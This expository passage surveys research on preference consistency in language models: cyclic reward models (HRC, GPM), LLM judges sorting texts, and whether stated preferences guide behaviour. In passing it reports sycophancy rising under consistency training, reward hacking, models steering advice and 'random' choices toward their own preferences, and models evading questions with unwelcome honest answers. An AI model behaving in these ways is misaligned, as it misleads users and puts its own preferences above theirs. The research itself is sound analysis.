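Training for consistency can also change other behaviour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests five consistency-training methods on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. On average across the methods, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose by 19.8 percent in the base model and hardly changed in the instruction-tuned one. Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how trainers score the model) fell by about 15 percent in both. A developer who adds a consistency penalty would therefore need to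 test other behaviours too.

### Rewards that allow cycles

Bradley–Terry rewards and GARP penalties both push a model towards a single ranking, which some researchers argue is the wrong target when the preferences come from many people. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which three people each rank three answers consistently, but their average preferences form a cycle. As in the mixture of three film rankings, each answer beats the next two thirds of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these averages gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50 percent chance for every pair, so it learns nothing from the three people's rankings.

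One way out is to use the preferences of one person at a time, which would suit a recommender that serves one described user. The other is to let the reward model represent cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, do this with a model called HRC, which adds a cyclic part to the Bradley–Terry scores. In its simplest form, each answer has a score r and a position on a circle, given by an angle θ:

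log odds of i over j = r(i) − r(j) + c × sin(θ(i) − θ(j))

Suppose *Heat* is at 0 degrees, *Fargo* at 120 and *Alien* at 240, all with the same score, and c is 0.8. *Alien* then beats *Fargo*, *Fargo* beats *Heat* and *Heat* beats *Alien*, each with a probability of two thirds, as in the three-person cycle. If the scores are instead 2 for *Alien*, 1 for *Fargo* and 0 for *Heat*, they outweigh the effect of the angles, and *Alien* beats *Heat* 79 percent of the time. HRC can therefore represent either a cycle or a ranking, depending on the data.

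An earlier design, the General Preference Model (GPM), has only the cyclic part. On a single circle, an answer beats only those less than half a turn behind it, so no answer can beat three others spaced evenly around the circle. Extra dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that with any fixed number of dimensions, GPM cannot represent an answer that beats every member of certain cycles. In HRC, an answer with a high enough score can beat them all.

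They trained all three kinds of model on the same human and synthetic comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must give the best of several answers the highest score. The table gives the average accuracy, using the better of two sizes for GPM and HRC.

| Preference model | Built on Gemma-2B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| GPM | 56.40% | 70.08% |
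| HRC | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The gains over the better alternative are 1.23 and 0.85 points. Small design changes had effects of a similar size; for example, removing one constraint from the larger HRC model built on Llama raised its accuracy by 0.58 points. Huang and colleagues highlight that HRC beat Bradley–Terry on both base models on questions with several equally good answers. But the reported percentages fit a set of 102 questions, which would make the lead two questions for Gemma and one for Llama.

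They also used the preference models to train a language model. In each round, the language model wrote several answers to a prompt, the preference model compared them, and training made the winning answers more likely. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests where an LLM judges the answers, the version trained with HRC won 46.8 percent of comparisons after three rounds, compared with 40.9 percent for the Bradley–Terry version and 42.1 percent for the GPM version.

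The HRC version also used a schedule that starts with the transitive part and phases in the cyclic part, so that result is weaker evidence about cycles than it seems. With the published settings, the weight on the cyclic part was 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the weight on the transitive part fell from 2 to 1.58. The best results therefore came from training that relied mainly on a single ranking.

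Training on cyclic preferences also changes what consistency can mean for the finished model. Because a cycle has no highest-scoring answer, the training goal becomes a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no rival beats more than half the time. For the three films in the cycle, the equilibrium is to recommend each a third of the time. If the menu contains only *Alien* and *Fargo*, it is to recommend *Alien* every time. Adding *Heat* raises *Fargo*'s share from zero to a third, equal to *Alien*'s, so a model that reached its training goal would violate IIA.

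It is still unknown how often models trained this way contradict themselves in practice. Rawat noted in March 2026 that nobody had run revealed-preference tests such as GARP on models trained with objectives that relax the Bradley–Terry assumption, and no such test appears to have been published since.

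## Whether more consistent preferences are better preferences

A recommender that always picks the film whose title comes first in the alphabet satisfies every axiom for menus, as any fixed ranking does. But if a user likes *Heat* best, followed by *Fargo*, *Casablanca* and *Alien*, this recommender picks the user's least favourite film on each of the eleven menus.

Suppose a second recommender picks the same user's favourite from every menu except one. Offered only *Heat* and *Fargo*, it picks *Fargo*. This violates alpha, because it picks *Heat* from the larger menus that contain both films, but ten of its eleven recommendations are still right.

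There are 20,736 ways to pick one film from each of the eleven menus. Only 24 satisfy alpha, one for each ranking of the four films, and the axioms give no reason to choose one ranking over another. Models can easily follow a ranking that has nothing to do with preference. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) asked five frontier models to rank possible donation recipients by preference and also alphabetically. The alphabetical rankings were nearly perfect and unrelated to the preference rankings.

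If the user has a fixed ranking, contradictions prove that some answers are wrong, because at least one of the three answers in a cycle must disagree with that ranking. If 12 percent of triples are cycles, at least 4 percent of the pairwise answers are wrong. But this is only a minimum, and a recommender with no cycles could still get every answer wrong.

### What a sorting program gains

Transitivity has a clear practical benefit when a program relies on it to skip comparisons. Liu and colleagues tested this with PairS, which ranks texts by merge sort. It sorts small groups of texts, then merges the groups by repeatedly comparing the best remaining text in each. The program infers the results of the skipped comparisons on the assumption that the judge is transitive, so ranking 16 texts takes at most 49 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

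If the judge's answers contain cycles, the ranking can depend on where the program starts. In the earlier example, *Alien* beats *Fargo*, *Fargo* beats *Heat* and *Casablanca*, *Heat* beats *Alien* and *Casablanca*, and *Casablanca* beats *Alien*.

- If the program starts with the groups {*Alien*, *Fargo*} and {*Heat*, *Casablanca*}, the final ranking is *Heat*, *Casablanca*, *Alien*, *Fargo*.
- If it starts with {*Fargo*, *Heat*} and {*Alien*, *Casablanca*}, the final ranking is *Fargo*, *Heat*, *Casablanca*, *Alien*.

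*Fargo* finishes last in one ranking and first in the other, although the judge's answers are the same.

Liu and colleagues used five models as judges to rank news summaries by coherence. They scored each ranking by its correlation with human ratings, where 100 is a perfect match. They repeated the test after averaging each judge's probabilities over both orders of each pair of summaries.

| Judge | Agreement with people on pairs | Transitivity, s_tran(5) | Ranking quality | Ranking quality, both orders averaged |
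|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 95.1 | 27.7 | 31.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.6 | 92.8 | 33.9 | 38.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.3 | 82.5 | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.8 | 91.0 | 37.7 | 38.9 |
| Phi-3-medium | 68.8 | 96.2 | 38.9 | 41.3 |

Phi-3-mini agreed with people slightly less often than GPT-3.5-turbo but produced slightly better rankings, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its higher transitivity. But Mistral-7B was more transitive than either and produced the worst rankings. Across the five models, ranking quality has a rank correlation of 0.9 with how often a model agrees with people and only 0.3 with its transitivity. Five models are too few for a reliable estimate, but the results suggest that transitivity helps mainly when two judges are about equally accurate.

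Liu and colleagues also report that averaging both orders helped most when a judge's verdicts depended heavily on order. The pattern holds perfectly if Phi-3-mini kept its verdict on 46.9 percent of swapped pairs, the figure given with these results. But elsewhere they give 66.9 percent for the same model and task, which would make Phi-3-mini less sensitive to order than Mistral-7B, even though it gained more from averaging.

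### What mistakes cost the user

Accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, but some mistakes are worse for the user than others. *LLM-as-a-Judge* therefore measures regret, the average value lost when a model picks the slate that the user values less. If a user values one slate at 0.9 and another at 0.6, picking the second loses 0.3 and picking the first loses nothing.

When the models chose between sets of items, the more transitive ones tended to have lower regret. The published scores for the eight models give a rank correlation between transitivity and regret of about −0.8 for films and −0.5 for Amazon products. There were clear exceptions. On films, for example, Llama-3.1-8B was much more transitive than Ministral-8B (0.44 against 0.10) but had much higher regret (0.32 against 0.18).

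The relationship disappeared when the models compared different orderings of news articles or songs, where a wrong choice made little difference. For a third task, in which the slates differed in both items and order, the paper gives two conflicting sets of regret figures, including 0.305 and 0.041 for Llama-3.1-8B on the same music data. The results from that task are therefore weak evidence either way.

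Even where the correlation is strong, it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would improve its recommendations. A more capable model might be both more consistent and better at judging what users like. Fine-tuning experiments are a better test because they change the consistency of a single model. In these experiments, REPAIR and ELSPR made judges more transitive with little change in their agreement with people.

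### Contradictions between near-equals

*Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that consistency scores give too much weight to comparisons between texts of nearly equal quality. Most contradictions occur in these comparisons, where a wrong verdict does little damage to the final ranking.

The argument uses the Bradley–Terry model. If the better of two texts has a score Δ higher than the other, then

log(probability of the expected verdict) − log(probability of the reverse) = Δ

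When two texts' scores differ by 0.2, the higher-scoring text wins 55 percent of the time, so a reversed verdict is hardly surprising. When they differ by 3, it wins 95 percent of the time, and a reversed verdict is 15 times stronger evidence against the scores on this logarithmic scale. A consistency score that counts both reversals equally does not reflect this difference.

In a simulation in the paper, every judge agreed with people on exactly 60 percent of pairs. The judges' rankings were worse when more of their mistakes were on pairs of texts that were far apart in quality.

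The researchers then tested six small models on two collections of 200 texts, showing every pair in both orders. In one collection, teachers had judged which texts were easier for students to understand. The table shows the results for four of the models on those texts.

| Judge | Same verdict after swapping, all pairs | Same verdict after swapping, pairs far apart | Triples that violate transitivity | Correlation with teachers' ranking |
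|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 46% | 27.2% | 0.676 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 90% | 10.7% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 96% | 9.9% | 0.825 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 96% | 7.8% | 0.830 |

Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict on most pairs when the texts swapped places, yet it ranked the texts almost as well as GPT-5.4-nano. Whenever its verdict changed, it had picked whichever text came first. Showing both orders turned those pairs into ties, and its remaining verdicts were enough to recover much of the ranking. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini had similar consistency scores but very different accuracy.

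Strict cycles made up 0.0 percent of triples for every judge. In most violations, a judge tied text A with B and B with C, but not A with C. A judge that cannot tell neighbouring texts apart can produce this pattern without making any mistakes.

Across both collections, consistency on pairs far apart had a correlation of 0.897 with ranking accuracy. Intransitivity had a correlation of −0.608, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The data don't fully support the paper's conclusion that intransitivity is too noisy to use for choosing a judge, because with only 12 combinations of judge and collection, the test could easily miss a real relationship of that size. All the texts also came from education, and the larger models often used as judges may behave differently.

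The same applies to recommender systems. If a user would enjoy two films equally, switching between them makes almost no difference to the user. But it could matter to the seller, who might be able to change which film is recommended by adding other options.

### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

A model's answers can fit a ranking closely without that ranking affecting what the model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas and some number of another species. They fitted one score per outcome to some of the choices and used the scores to predict the rest. The predictions were correct 94.4 percent of the time on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and type of outcome.

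They then tested whether the models would work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation for a supposed competition, in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. One version of the prompt offered an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and another offered one from the bottom third. Three LLM judges compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each prompt had offered.

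| Difference between the prompts | First version judged better | Clear effects, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Urged to do well or not | 76.8% | 25 |
| Told it was "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |

A 51.2 percent win rate is indistinguishable from chance. The second and third rows show that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement. Offering to fund a harmful cause also lowered quality, so the models did not ignore the stated outcome. A larger gap between the two outcomes' scores did not change the result, and neither did reasoning on the essay task. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models.

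Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) report some evidence in the other direction in *Value Leakage*. They told newer models to send bitcoin to a named recipient using a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. The models tried more often for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8. The experiment was exploratory, and the recipients differed in other ways that could affect persistence. It also measured only persistence, which may depend on a model's preferences even if the quality of its writing doesn't.

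Advice is closer to what a recommender does, and it is much more strongly linked to a model's preferences. When Slama and colleagues asked models which of two recipients a user should donate to, the resulting rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' own preferences. The similarity between this question and the one used to measure those preferences probably raised the correlation. But they also report that the advice followed the models' preferences in tests with simulated users, some of whom had conflicting priorities. On reading questions where a correct answer would earn money for a recipient, only two models did better for recipients they preferred, and preference changed their accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

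A recommender may be consistent because it follows its own preferences instead of the user's. Betley and colleagues asked models to choose completely at random between two leisure activities for a user. How often GPT-5.5 picked an activity correlated at 0.82 with how much it said it liked that activity. Giving it a coin-flip tool reduced the correlation to 0.14. The model may partly have been picking what it thought was good for the user, but its stated liking usually explained the choices better.

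Greater consistency also doesn't make those preferences more helpful. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, cycles were rarer in more capable models, but all twenty models avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. Requests for product or service recommendations were also among the questions the models least often chose to answer.

Preferences measured in one setting may not predict choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers to direct questions and uses them to predict the final round of several games, where no later moves can affect the choice. The predictions differed from the observed outcomes, most consistently in how much money the model earned. Satisfying an axiom on a set of questions is therefore limited evidence about a model's choices in a different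 context.

### When an added option should change the choice

Some violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) are reasonable. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave a classic example in *Games and Decisions* (1957). A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon over steak. The waiter then mentions that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs, and the diner switches to steak. The diner wants neither of the new dishes, but their presence suggests that the kitchen is good enough to cook a steak well.

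An added option can also help a chooser work something out. *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, an online essay, gives an example with three bets:

- **A** pays £10 if 1 + 1 = 2.
- **B** pays £30 if the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1.
- **C** pays £20 if 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173.

Someone who sees only A and B has no quick way to factor the number. Prime numbers above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so B is worth less than £7.50 and A is the better choice. Adding C reveals a possible factorisation, which they can confirm with a few seconds of multiplication. The smallest factor is 71, so B pays £30 and becomes the best choice. Adding C therefore rightly changes the choice between A and B, even though nobody picks C.

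One reply to the essay is that a person who had already seen C would choose B even when offered only A and B. This suggests testing a recommender with prompts that each list all the films, then state which ones are available and that a program drew them at random. If adding *Heat* to the available films still reverses the choice between *Alien* and *Fargo*, new information about the user cannot justify the reversal.

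A chooser's aims can also excuse an apparent inconsistency. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Amartya Sen argued that choices cannot contradict one another as statements can, and that they conflict only in light of what the chooser is trying to do. For example, a polite guest might leave the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two. These choices look inconsistent only if we ignore the guest's aim of not taking the last apple.

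A recommender's stated aim is to serve the user, so a tester can ask whether a change in its choices serves the user. But Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that research on recommender systems lacks a coherent account of how people's preferences relate to their choices and welfare, so this aim needs more explanation than it usually gets. A recommender could consistently predict a user's clicks and still leave the user worse off.

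The need for variety gives a recommender another good reason to violate IIA. Suppose a user wants two films for a weekend and rates *Alien* 10, *Heat* 9, *Aliens* (the sequel to *Alien*) 8 and *Fargo* 7.

 *Aliens* is the sequel to *Alien*, and seeing both in one weekend takes 3 points off the total.

| Menu | Best pair | Total | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien*, *Aliens*, *Fargo* | *Alien* and *Fargo* | 17 | 15 |
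| *Heat*, *Aliens*, *Fargo* | *Heat* and *Aliens* | 17 | 16 |

The list includes *Fargo* instead of *Aliens* on the first menu and the reverse on the second, although the user's tastes are the same. A recommender that scored each film on its own would satisfy IIA but recommend *Alien* and *Aliens* from the first menu, a pair worth only 15.

### The price of redefining the options

Defenders of IIA can reply that these examples describe the options badly. On their view, the weekend user is choosing between pairs of films, each with a fixed value whatever else is on offer. Likewise, steak in a restaurant that serves snails is a different option from steak in one that might not, and taking the last apple is different from taking one of two. With the options described this way, none of the choices violates IIA.

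Redefining the options makes the axiom harder to test. A catalogue of 100 films yields about 75 million slates of five, so a tester will rarely see a recommender choose between the same two slates on different menus. It also makes the axiom weaker, because two choices can conflict only if they involve the same options. The table shows how many of the 20,736 ways to choose from the eleven menus satisfy alpha under three descriptions.

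| What counts as the same option | Ways to choose that satisfy alpha |
|---|---|
| The same film | 24 |
| The same film, with *Heat* on both menus or on neither | 96 |
| The same film on exactly the same menu | 20,736 |

Under the last description, every recommender passes, including one that picks at random once from each menu. The axiom is useful only if something limits which differences between menus count, and that limit cannot come from the choices themselves. A tester has to decide what could reasonably matter to the user, such as whether two films belong to the same series, and should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise, the tester could excuse any violation by redefining which differences count.

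Some violations remain hard to justify under any sensible description of the choice. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, neither new information nor variety could justify a change in preference when the inferior third option was added.
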